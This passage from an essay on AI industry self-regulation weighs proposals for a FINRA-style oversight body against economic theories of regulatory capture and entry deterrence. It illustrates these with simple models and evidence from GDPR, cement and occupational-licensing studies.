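Thomas's two articles differ on board seats and funding, both of which critics care about. In April he wanted each member company to have a board seat and the developers to fund the body through fees. By July he preferred elected seats, because a governor elected by several companies is less likely to push a rule that helps only one. He also moved the charge from the developers to the companies that sell computing power, which would pass it on to their customers. No developer could then threaten to withhold its fee. But small developers and users of open-weight models would also pay if they ran their models on American infrastructure,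 and most of them would have no vote.

The voting rules could matter as much as the size of the board. If there were a dozen members with one vote each, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would together have a quarter of the votes. If votes depended on computing power, they would probably have a majority. Google has also invested in Anthropic, and Thomas mentions voting blocs based on cross-ownership as one reason for an independent majority.

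This design disadvantages open-weight models most. Companies that deploy them would have to follow the supervising agency's rules but would have no part in the self-regulatory body. Foreign developers would have to meet the body's requirements without a vote or a board seat. Thomas has a serious argument for excluding foreign developers: members would handle secret tests of cyber and biological capabilities, and foreign nationals cannot get the necessary security clearances. He also points out that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they did not write.

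A foreign open-weight model could run in the United States only if it met domestic requirements. Its maker has little reason to apply for approval, so American companies that want to use the model would have to bear the cost. To ease that burden, Thomas proposes a public registry of approved models, which the government would test at its own expense. A company using a registered model would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards or made the model more dangerous.

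The best open-weight models are Chinese and cost much less to use than the leading American ones. They limit what the dominant developers can charge, so a slow registry would greatly benefit OpenAI and Anthropic even if nobody designed it to. Thomas would have the supervising agency, not the members, set the rules for open-weight models. That is one of the better safeguards in his proposal, though the members would still have drafted many of the domestic requirements that foreign models must meet.

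### The case for letting the industry pay

Supporters of industry funding first point to the shortage of government expertise that Dickinson described. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. A self-regulatory organization could pay that much, but Congress does not let civil servants earn it.

An industry-funded body could also update its rules quickly. FINRA can put minor rule changes into effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger revisions often take a few months. Under a similar system, an AI body could replace an outdated test long before Congress scheduled a hearing. AI guidance can become outdated quickly. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the principles in an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

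Thomas also argues that the cost of compliance would not keep newcomers out, because training a frontier model already takes billions of dollars. The arithmetic supports him on the budget. A staff of 300 at $1 million each would cost $300 million a year. Split equally among a dozen members, that is $25 million each, or about 1 percent of the cost of a $2.5 billion training run.

But a rule can hurt a competitor without costing much on average. Thomas relies on this when he predicts that members will support enforcement. Each company finds different rules expensive, so he expects that some company will always gain when the body enforces a particular standard against the others. That company would also gain from writing a standard that its competitors find expensive. This may balance out among the members, because OpenAI can block a rule that suits only Google. But members share an interest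 in rules that burden foreign developers and developers of open-weight models, who have no vote. The defense is therefore weaker against the charge, which is mostly about competition from outside the group.

### The case against

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were paid before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and the ratings were far too generous. The comparison fits the White House accord closely, since each developer hires its own auditor and could in principle hire a more lenient one next year. It fits a compulsory body less well, because a developer could not choose a different overseer and, under the July version of Thomas's design, would not pay the body directly.

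Overseers can depend on developers for more than funding. Public governors can acquire new conflicts of interest after they join, which Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift", and evaluators may hope for a job at a company they evaluate. Thomas proposes that developers lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. These staff would bring recent knowledge and later return to their employers.

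The coverage threshold creates a further conflict of interest, because only developers above it would pay the costs and vote on the rules. A high threshold would spare small developers the expense but leave them without a vote. Thomas acknowledges that the existing members would want to set the threshold to their own advantage, so he would let the supervising agency update it, with the members' body only giving advice.

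### Splitting up the regulator

Besides the board, Nguyen and colleagues want funders outside the industry to pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. Each company would commit money and access to its models together, for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. These measures would deal with much of the dependence on the companies, provided that someone outside the industry agreed to pay for the standards.

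Frazier (2026) objects to putting so much power in one private body in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*. A body that could expel a developer or stop a release could decide which companies compete. The Constitution limits how far Congress can hand such power to private parties, so the government would have to supervise the body closely, which would reduce the speed that justified creating it.

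Frazier would instead create several specialized private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. One for biological risks might report to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would set the capability thresholds and a minimum standard for testing. A federal agency would make any decision to punish a developer or block a model, or would promptly review it before it took effect. A small company with a single-purpose model could skip tests irrelevant to its product. But a newcomer with a general-purpose model might have to satisfy several bodies at once. Frazier concedes that developers might seek out the most lenient body.

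| Question | White House Accord | Google and Hassabis | Thomas's July design | Frazier's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards? | Each company, with joint meetings on best practices | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | The members' body, with the supervising agency's approval | Specialized private bodies, above a minimum that CAISI sets |
| Who pays? | Each company hires its own auditor | The industry | Sellers of computing power, who pass on the cost | Not specified |
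| Who is covered? | Six signatories | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first; foreign models too | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations; separate rules for open-weight models | Models above CAISI's capability thresholds |
| Who can block a release? | Nobody | Unclear, though taking part would become a condition of release | The members' body, through required tests, subject to appeal | A federal agency, or a private body after agency review |
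| What is the penalty? | None | Not specified | Extra tests or monitoring; suspension or large fines for major violations | Sanctions that an agency imposes or reviews |
| Do smaller and open-weight developers have a seat? | Only signatories attend the meetings | Not specified | Domestic developers above the threshold vote; foreign developers and companies that deploy open-weight models do not | Not specified |

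## Economic theory: when a payment or a rule protects existing firms

Developers would fund most of the proposed oversight regimes through audit fees, membership fees or the price of computing power. These costs can leave a company better off if they burden its competitors enough. Economists worked out when this happens by studying oil refiners, truckers and mining companies, and their results apply only partly to AI developers.

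### Why an industry may prefer a rule to cash

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler asked why the American oil industry had obtained import quotas from the government instead of money. The quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, while about $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry. He answered that new refiners could have claimed a share of any cash subsidy, whereas control over entry keeps the gain with existing firms. He hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

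Industries also seek rules against substitutes, as butter producers did against margarine. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler found that states set looser weight limits where railroad hauls were long, because trucks threatened the railroads less there. In AI, the closest equivalent to such a substitute is the open-weight model.

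Stigler also saw limits to what an industry can get from regulation, one being that politicians give small firms more influence than the market does. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 percent. An exemption for small AI developers is therefore weak evidence against capture, since Stigler would expect politicians to add one even to a rule that the large firms had asked for.

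Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now treat it as the founding text on the subject. He regarded burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, as exceptions that his theory could explain. An objection in ProMarket (2021) is that industries have fought too many new regulations for the theory to explain how regulation begins. This is a weakness in applying the theory to AI, where legislators have yet to write most of the rules.

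When the economist Bruce Yandle went to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he was surprised that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains their fear using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for such laws on moral grounds, bootleggers support them because they sell more when the legal shops are shut, and regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer. In AI, the Baptists would be people who want dangerous models tested before release, and the bootlegger would be a developer that can afford the tests more easily than its competitors. Dickinson describes the result as turning public fears into "private moats".

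The theory does not show that the Baptists are wrong, since alcohol harms people whoever profits from the law. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". He also expected some protection to weaken over time. AT&T's telephone monopoly weakened when microwave and satellite links offered a way around its wires, and the rules that had protected the company then kept it out of growing markets. A rule based on training computation could likewise hinder the AI developers that wanted it if someone found a cheaper way to build capable models.

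### Raising rivals' costs

A dominant firm that sells below cost to drive out competitors loses more than they do, because it sells more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a cheaper strategy. If the firm can make its rivals' production more expensive, they cut output, and the firm can immediately raise its price or market share, even if no rival leaves the market. The paper's example is a mandatory product standard, which can exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

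In their model, one large firm sets the price, and a fringe of small firms produces until the cost of one more unit equals that price. The large firm gains from a rule if the rule raises the price at which it can sell its old output by more than it raises its average cost. Suppose the large firm has 60 percent of the market, and a rule adds $1 to the fringe's cost per unit. If a 1 percent price increase reduces total demand by 0.5 percent and raises the fringe's output by 2 percent, the price goes up by about 62 cents. A rule that costs the large firm 40 cents a unit is then profitable for it. If customers are more sensitive to price and the same increase reduces demand by 2 percent, the price goes up by only 29 cents and the large firm loses.

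This assumes that the rule applies to every firm in the fringe. If customers could download a Chinese open-weight model and run it without regulators knowing, OpenAI could not raise its prices as much, and a costly rule would be more likely to hurt the company.

A requirement that applies equally to all firms can still burden some more than others. Salop and Scheffman cite a case in which large, mechanized mining companies accepted an industry-wide wage agreement that raised costs more for their smaller, more labor-intensive competitors. Even if costs rise equally for all firms, industry profits can increase when barriers already keep newcomers out and customers have few alternatives. Customers may also gain if the rule makes the product worth more to them, as an audit could if it let hospitals trust a model.

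Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that economists studying how firms raise their rivals' costs have mostly looked at variable costs, which grow with output. Many compliance costs in AI are closer to fixed. A board committee or a test for biological risks costs roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a billion. Fixed costs don't change the price that a given number of competing firms would charge, but they affect how many firms the market can support.

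### How many firms the market can support

Suppose *n* identical firms each earn 100/(*n*+1)² before fixed costs, the textbook result when firms choose how much to sell and the demand curve is a straight line. Entering the market costs 4. With four firms, each earns 100/25 = 4, exactly the cost of entry. A fifth firm would reduce each firm's earnings to 2.78, so it stays out.

Now the government introduces a rule that costs each firm 1, whatever its size. A firm must now earn 5 to break even, but each firm earns only 4 when there are four in the market. With three firms, each earns 6.25 and keeps 1.25. The three gain from the rule because having one fewer competitor raises each firm's earnings by 2.25, which is more than the rule costs it.

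| Cost of the rule to each firm | Firms in the market | Net profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 3 | 2.21 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 2.25 | 3 | 0 |
| 2.30 | 2 | 4.81 |

At a cost of 2.25 the gain is gone. Slightly above that, the third firm can't cover its costs either, and the remaining two firms gain again.

The cheapest rule in the table benefits the three firms most. Its cost of 0.04 is 1 percent of the entry cost, the same proportion as a $25 million fee on a $2.5 billion training run. This result depends on the fourth firm starting exactly at break-even, so that any extra cost keeps it out. If entry cost 3 instead of 4, four firms would each net 1, and a rule that cost 0.5 would halve their profits without keeping any of them out. Existing firms benefit only when the rule keeps out a rival that would otherwise enter.

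The result also depends on the model's other assumptions. Firms are identical, so the model leaves out a newcomer with a better product, which might enter anyway and displace a weaker firm. The rule's cost is fixed, and customers will not pay more for a compliant product. The number of firms must also be a whole number. Losing one firm would hardly change what the rest earn in a market with hundreds, but it could change their earnings a lot at the frontier of AI.

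If the government exempts the fourth firm, that firm needs only 4 and enters. The other three have already spent their entry costs, so they stay, but each ends up 1 short instead of 1.25 ahead. This gives them good reason to oppose the exemption, or to prefer a coverage threshold that the newcomer will cross as soon as it becomes a serious rival.

Customers pay higher prices when the fourth firm stays out. On the textbook assumptions, the rule that costs 1 makes customers worse off by 3.875, while the three existing firms together gain 3.75. The net loss is only 0.125 because society saves the fourth firm's entry cost. A rule that prevented more than 0.125 worth of harm would be worth having overall, though customers would pay for it through higher prices and the existing firms would profit.

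Whether the rule prevents harm depends on what it makes firms do. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI vendor that must meet a visible documentation standard to make a sale, but whose real safety work is harder to observe. In their numerical example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does no safety work. When customers find it expensive to switch and no outsider has a right to audit, the vendor meets the visible standard exactly and lowers the chance of harm only to 37 percent. Easier switching lowers it to 27 percent, and adding independent audit rights lowers it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a documentation rule could keep a fourth firm out while adding little safety.

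The entry model also applies to compulsory gifts of shares. Suppose every developer, including any newcomer, had to give the government 5 percent of its stock. Investors in a fourth firm would put in 4 and get back 95 percent of 4, or 3.8, so they would stay away. The other three firms would each net about 1.94. A company that gives away 5 percent on its own does not change what a rival can earn. OpenAI has suggested that other companies give similar stakes, but in this model that would deter entry only if newcomers had to give them too. A tax on profits left after a firm has recovered its entry cost would not deter the fourth firm, because it would have no such profits.

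### Paying for consent

Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that voters do not appear in Yandle's 1983 article. To include them, suppose the public could impose a restraint on the large developers, such as a tax or a duty to let competitors build on their systems. The public accepts a payment instead if the payment exceeds the restraint's value to the public multiplied by the chance that the restraint would be imposed. The developers offer the payment if it is less than the restraint's expected cost to them.

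When the restraint is a plain levy, these conditions leave little room for a deal. A levy that costs the developers $10 billion also raises $10 billion, so any payment large enough for the public is too large for the companies, unless the two sides disagree about how likely the levy is to pass. If the public thinks the chance is 2 percent and the companies fear it is 10 percent, any payment between $200 million and $1 billion suits both.

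A deal to drop a restraint is easier to reach when the restraint costs developers more than it is worth to the people who decide. The restraint may simply be badly designed, in which case buying it out is a good idea. But it may also be that much of the benefit would have gone to people outside the negotiation. In the invented example below, the restraint has a 50 percent chance of becoming law, and today's voters accept a payment of 4 to drop it.

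| Group | Value of the restraint | Expected value | Effect of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's voters | 6 | 3 | +1 |
| Large developers | −10 | −5 | +1 |
| Entrants | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Future users | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| People abroad | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The restraint was worth having, since its benefits of 14 exceed its cost of 10. But voters and developers each gain 1 by trading it away, so the deal makes sense for both of them. Everyone else loses 4 in total.

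Companies that don't exist yet can't lobby. Future users can't vote on the deal, though a permanent public fund could pay those who become citizens. People abroad have the least protection. An American dividend does nothing for a call-center worker in Manila who loses a job to an American model. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes foreign ownership in its model of an automated economy. In that model, income from foreign-owned AI leaves the country, and domestic inequality is the same whether foreign shareholders or an autonomous AI receives it.

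*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) examines how governments could use an AI monopolist's profits to compensate workers. It also discusses a related model by Athey and Scott Morton, in which a country imports AI from a seller that sets its price strategically, and that price affects the wages of the importing country's displaced workers. Much of the profit that could compensate those workers would be in the seller's country.

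Even when voters are a party to the bargain, officials accept or refuse it on their behalf and may settle for less than well-informed voters would.

*The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains* (Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef, 2009) models a similar exchange between a dictator and citizens. The dictator offers just enough money and policy concessions to make citizens prefer the deal to an uprising. A dictator with more revenue minds giving away another dollar less, so the mix can shift from policy concessions toward money. In data on 80 non-democratic states between 1975 and 1999, states with 10 percent more non-tax revenue per person spent about 2 percent more on welfare. They also had slightly fewer political rights, with a doubling of revenue associated with a fall of about one point on a 100-point scale.

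One result contradicts the model. A greater threat to the ruler should increase both welfare and rights, but less stable states spent less on welfare while granting more rights. When Desai and colleagues ran the same analysis on democracies, non-tax revenue still went with higher welfare spending but had no significant relationship with political rights. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that money replaces influence under dictators, but not where voters can remove the government. This limits the analogy with AI, as does the fact that an AI company, unlike a dictator, cannot decide how much influence citizens have.

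### Promises that lapse

A voluntary payment can stop once the threat that prompted it has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise*, used this commitment problem to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them. In their model, a poor majority can threaten revolution only in some years. The rich can offer money in those years, but the poor know it will stop when the danger is over. If dangerous years are rare, no temporary payment is enough, and the rich must hand over the power to set taxes. If dangerous years are frequent, the payments keep coming and the poor accept them. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state while its elite kept power.

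Suppose Congress would pass a strict AI law only after a major accident, about one year in ten. If AI companies paid each American $10 in those years and nothing in the others, the payments would average $1 a year. A permanent levy that provided each American $5 a year, passed while the public was still angry, would be worth five times as much. Anthropic has promised only that its board may add shares to its fund, so its contributions could also stop when the threat of a law fades. Shares that a company has irrevocably handed over are less vulnerable, because they remain a claim on profits after public attention has moved on. In this respect, OpenAI's proposed gift, if completed, would be better than a series of annual donations.

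A concession can also lead to larger demands. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999), in *Democratization or Repression*, argue that people may see a small concession as a sign of weakness. A 5 percent gift might persuade voters that the companies are frightened and can afford much more.

Making promises binding can leave the public worse off. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) published a simplified, one-round version of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory when it awarded them a share of the economics prize. Suppose the masses are 80 percent of the population, everyone would have an income of 100 under democracy, and a revolution would destroy 40 percent of the economy. If the masses would rather revolt than live under the elite, and no promise is binding, the elite concedes democracy and everyone gets 100. If promises are binding, the elite keeps power and the two sides split the gain from avoiding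 a revolution. Each member of the masses then pays the elite 15 to be left untaxed and ends up with 85, which is more than the 60 a revolution would leave them but less than the 100 they would have under democracy. By the same logic, an enforceable dividend could relieve the pressure that would otherwise have given the public more control over AI.

The comparison is imperfect because AI developers fear legislation rather than revolution, and Americans already have the vote. Voters can renew the threat of legislation at every election, much as in the German case, where frequent threats make continued payments believable. Voluntary promises may therefore be more reliable than the theory's best-known result implies, provided that voters still care about the issue and Congress can still act. The closest equivalents to extending the vote would be a statute, board seats or an outside right to audit,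 since each would remain in place after public anger faded.

Historians and economists also dispute the original account. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, question whether the threat of revolution in Britain was serious enough by itself to persuade the elite. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread Earl Grey's statements about the Reform Act of 1832. Neither objection affects the point that a promise is worth little when its maker can safely break it. Acemoglu and Robinson did, however, have to correct the first proposition of their model. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction.

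### When the state owns shares

A government that accepts shares in the companies it regulates gains when their profits rise, even when weak competition is the reason. Stigler noted that a tariff on oil would have kept "the profits of exclusion for the treasury", whereas import quotas gave them to private companies. A public stake gives the treasury part of the profits from excluding competitors.

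In the entry model, the three firms gain a total of 3.75 when a rule keeps the fourth firm out. A government that owns 5 percent of their shares receives about 0.19 of that, and one that owns 50 percent receives about 1.88. Customers lose 3.875 in either case. If all the customers were citizens and the government counted their losses in full, it would still let the fourth firm in. But it may give those losses less weight, because dividends appear in its budget while higher prices do not, and because some customers are foreigners. If half of them live abroad, citizens lose only 1.94, barely more than the 1.88 that a government with a 50 percent stake receives.

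If a better start-up replaced OpenAI, the government's tax receipts might stay the same while its OpenAI shares lost most of their value. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses using AI taxes to fund oversight. Such funding can create a milder version of the conflict of interest if the regulator's budget rises and falls with the industry's revenue. Congress could avoid that by fixing the budget in advance.

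The conflict might be hard to avoid in the long run. Growiec and colleagues expect that if AI could do all essential work, nearly all income would go to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. They conclude that the most likely way to achieve a lasting reduction in inequality would then be to give everyone capital, or a basic income funded by capital taxes. A government in such an economy would depend on capital income whether it collected it as dividends or taxes. Refusing OpenAI's shares would not change that, though the government could still choose whose capital to depend on.

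Voting shares would let the government pursue aims besides profit. It could vote for more safety testing, or for letting competitors use a model on fair terms. But it would still have a financial interest in the company, and a government that both regulates a company and votes its shares has more ways to favor it. Whether the government used its votes well would depend on who cast them and what duties they had.

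Holding a broad index fund would change the government's financial interest, because the fund also owns businesses that buy AI. Suppose a fund held 5 percent of the three AI firms and 5 percent of all their customers. If the fourth firm stayed out, the fund would gain 5 percent of 3.75 from the AI firms and lose 5 percent of 3.875 from their customers, a slight net loss. Real index funds don't own households or unlisted start-ups, so they would bear only part of the harm. A gift of OpenAI shares becomes an index fund only after someone sells most of them and buys shares in other companies. A deadline for selling the OpenAI shares would therefore reduce the government's interest in OpenAI's profits, but voting rights would not.

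## Natural experiments: what privacy, licensing and environmental rules did to entry

In the entry model, a small fixed cost kept out a fourth firm only because that firm was just breaking even. How much entry a rule prevents in practice has to be measured. Economists can't assign rules to companies at random, but a rule that starts on a fixed date or stops at a border sometimes comes close to random assignment.

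### How the comparison works, and how it fails

Suppose start-ups in Europe close 100 funding deals a month before a new European rule and 90 afterwards, while deals in the United States grow from 100 to 110. If European deals would otherwise have grown as fast as American ones, they would also have reached 110, so the rule reduced European deals by 20 a month, or about 18 percent of that 110. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

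The assumption about growth can easily be wrong. If investors moved ten deals from Europe to America because of the rule, Europe lost ten deals, but the comparison shows a loss of twenty. Companies may also react before the rule starts, or something else may happen at the same time.

All of these problems affect research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018, so companies had two years to prepare. It covers any company that targets people in the EU, wherever the company is, which makes it hard to find unaffected firms. The maximum fine is 4 percent of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger, which can be more than a small company earns in a year.

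### Websites kept Google and dropped its competitors

Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors and host videos. Many vendors handle personal data, so a website could lower its legal risk by using fewer of them. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018 and recorded which vendors each site contacted. They connected through France so that the sites would treat them as visitors protected by the law.

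The average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4 within a week of the deadline. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by summing the squares of the vendors' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. The figure for all vendors rose from 146 to 171.

| Type of vendor | Vendors per site, after 1 week | Concentration, after 1 week | Vendors per site, after 27 weeks | Concentration, after 27 weeks |
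|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4% | +17.3% | +0.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | +25.3% | −6.3% | +6.3% |
| Visitor measurement | −10.9% | +5.8% | −1.6% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | +3.8% | −3.2% | −3.6% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +2.3% | +5.0% | −1.5% |
| Privacy compliance | +22.9% | +4.9% | +123.6% | +56.5% |

Google and Facebook account for the increase. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one, it kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Among the other vendors, concentration fell by 6 percent. Google may still have lost customers, because concentration is calculated from market shares and the market shrank.

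Most of the effect had disappeared by December. This is good evidence against a lasting effect of GDPR as enforced in 2018, but regulators barely enforced it. They fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites had time to learn what regulators would tolerate. The effect lasted longest in advertising, which regulators had criticized most. Johnson and colleagues also had no control group, and they trust their estimates for the first week more than the later ones. Vendor use had grown by about 6 percent in the year before the deadline, so even after returning to its old level, it may have been lower than it would have been without GDPR.

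The result applies fairly well to companies that sell AI to other businesses. A hospital that is unsure what a new AI law requires may choose OpenAI over a start-up for the same reason that websites kept Google, even if both companies face identical compliance costs. The result is much less informative about whether a newcomer could train a frontier model.

### Did the law destroy a third of all apps?

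*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest effect. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and entry of new apps fell by 47 percent.

Users hardly missed the apps that left, which accounted for an average of 3.3 percent of total usage. The apps that developers never launched may have mattered more. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as entry overall, so the decline was not limited to apps that would have failed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps.

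*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) attributes much of the exit to Google. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and in 2018 it began its first large removal of outdated apps. Google's store lost more than 100,000 apps on a single day in late March, two months before the GDPR deadline. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable drop.

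Janßen and colleagues report that 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers had left the store within a year, compared with 37.7 to 50 percent in six countries outside the EU. They conclude that the law affected apps everywhere, but a cleanup by Google would produce the same pattern. In favor of their conclusion, apps that asked for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as those that did not.

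The fall in entry is harder to attribute to Google because entry also halved in Apple's store. But the decline there began in the second half of 2017, and Apple had started to reject apps built from commercial templates that year. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The law clearly deterred some developers, though probably not enough to explain the whole 47 percent fall in entry.

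This evidence carries over poorly to frontier AI. Someone who builds an app in a few weekends may give up when legal fees exceed the expected revenue, but the same fees would be negligible for a frontier developer. The evidence is more relevant to people who build small products on open-weight models.

### Investors stayed closer to home

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture funding in the EU and the United States between 2014 and 2019. After enforcement of the GDPR began, monthly deals for EU start-ups fell by 26.1 percent relative to American ones. First-round deals, which get a company started, fell by 17.8 percent.

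The pattern across companies makes the GDPR a plausible cause of the fall in investment. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the fall was about 31 percent for companies that relied more on data and 30 percent for those up to three years old. Comparing the EU with countries outside both the EU and the United States gave similar results, so money moving from Europe to America can't fully explain the fall. The effect was largest in the first six months.

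In a later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent. Deals by EU investors fell by 13 percent, which was not statistically significant. A revised version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that do not, on both sides of the Atlantic, to remove the effect of any shock that hit all European start-ups equally. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones still fell by 19.2 percent in the data-dependent industries.

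Uncertainty may have deterred these investors as much as cost did. Courts had not yet tested the law's standards, and many start-ups depended on large platforms that explained their compliance plans only around the deadline. An AI start-up that builds on Anthropic's models could likewise have to wait for Anthropic to decide how it will comply.

This GDPR result probably matters most for frontier AI, because a challenger has to raise billions of dollars from outsiders before it earns much. However, investors who put a billion dollars into one company can afford to study the law closely, and many already know the industry's regulators. They could therefore react less strongly than a fund making its first small investment abroad.

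### Small average costs

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied about 277,000 patent-holding companies outside the EU and compared those in industries that sold more to EU consumers with those in industries that sold less. Among technology companies in the industries that sold more to the EU, profits fell by 2.1 percent and sales did not change. The effect on profits tapered off after a year, so the companies seem to have had a one-time expense for new systems.

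Smaller companies bore most of the burden. The news site Tech Monitor reported figures from an earlier version of the study, in which profits fell by 4.6 percent at large IT companies and about 12 percent at small ones. The published average is lower than either figure, so these numbers are better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is. Frey told Tech Monitor that the law had "benefitted bigger technology companies at the expense of smaller ones". On those figures, though, profits fell at the big companies too, so they gained on their competitors without the higher profits that would make such a rule worth lobbying for.

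Frey and Presidente do not claim to have proved that the law caused the losses. Their database overrepresents large, old and productive firms and can't reliably show when a company opens or closes, so it provides little evidence about entry.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has the lowest cost estimates, based on seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after enforcement of the GDPR began, EU firms stored 26 percent less data than similar American firms and used 15 percent less computing. From this, Demirer and colleagues infer that the law made data 22 percent more expensive. But data is a small part of what most firms spend, so total production costs rose by only about 0.6 percent in software and 0.1 percent in manufacturing.

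This is strong evidence against the idea that GDPR crippled the average European business. It is weaker evidence about entry, because the estimate leaves out fixed costs such as a first legal review or a data protection officer. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that estimate total compliance costs at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. If the small business had 100 employees and the large one had 20,000, the small one would pay $17,000 per employee and the large one $3,500.

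The cost of data also rose less for larger firms and for firms that used a lot of computing relative to data. Demirer told MIT Sloan that policymakers may want to exempt firms based on size. The study leaves out multinationals, so it can't show how Google or Microsoft fared.

### Cement: the cost of getting in and the cost of staying in

Stephen Ryan's *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012) separates two costs that the privacy studies mostly combine. Ryan studied American cement makers before and after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Cement is expensive to move over land, so each region has only a few plants. The amendments required anyone who wanted to build a new plant to pass additional environmental checks.

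Nobody publishes the full cost of entering the cement industry, so Ryan estimated how much a new plant could expect to earn and inferred what entry must have cost for companies to build as rarely as they did. Running costs hardly changed after 1990, but the sunk cost of entry, which a company can't recover if it leaves, rose significantly. Ryan estimated the resulting loss to buyers and producers at between $810 million and $3.2 billion, not counting any benefit from cleaner air.

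Ryan found that the owners of existing plants gained from the law, even though their compliance costs alone would suggest a loss. Higher running costs affect every plant, whereas higher sunk costs affect only companies that haven't built yet. Two rules with the same total cost can therefore have opposite effects on existing firms, so the total isn't enough to predict which firms will want a rule.

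Few companies enter the cement industry, so Ryan's estimate depends heavily on his model. Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson reached a compatible result in 2000 with a simpler comparison of counties. Counties that failed federal air-quality standards had to impose stricter rules on new polluting plants, and 26 to 45 percent fewer of these plants opened there than would otherwise have been expected. Some of the missing plants opened in cleaner counties instead, so the national loss was smaller.

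The cement industry resembles frontier AI more than the app market does, because it has few competitors and requires a huge initial investment. But a cement plant lasts for decades, while OpenAI has to replace its best model every few months. If each new model must be tested before release, testing would be much like a running cost for OpenAI. Exempting models already on the market would protect their makers only until those models were out of date. Ryan's sunk cost is more like the cost of what a developer must set up once, such as secure facilities or a team that knows how to get a model through the tests.

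### Licenses and quality

Some proposals for AI would let only approved developers release powerful models, a rule that would work much like an occupational license. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license more than others, and found that licensing raised wages by about 15 percent and reduced employment by about 29 percent.

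Customers paid higher prices, but they also valued the service more, which made up for about 80 percent of the increase. Kleiner and Soltas inferred this from how much people kept buying, without inspecting the work. Overall, licensing destroyed about 12 percent of the value that the occupation created for workers and customers. Workers bore 70 percent of that loss because higher wages did not fully compensate them for the training.

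Direct evidence on whether licensing improves quality is mixed. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an online platform for home services and found that customers cared much more about reviews and prices than about whether a worker had a license. Where licensing laws were stricter, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied. However, Mark Anderson and colleagues found that early twentieth-century laws requiring midwives to be licensed reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent.

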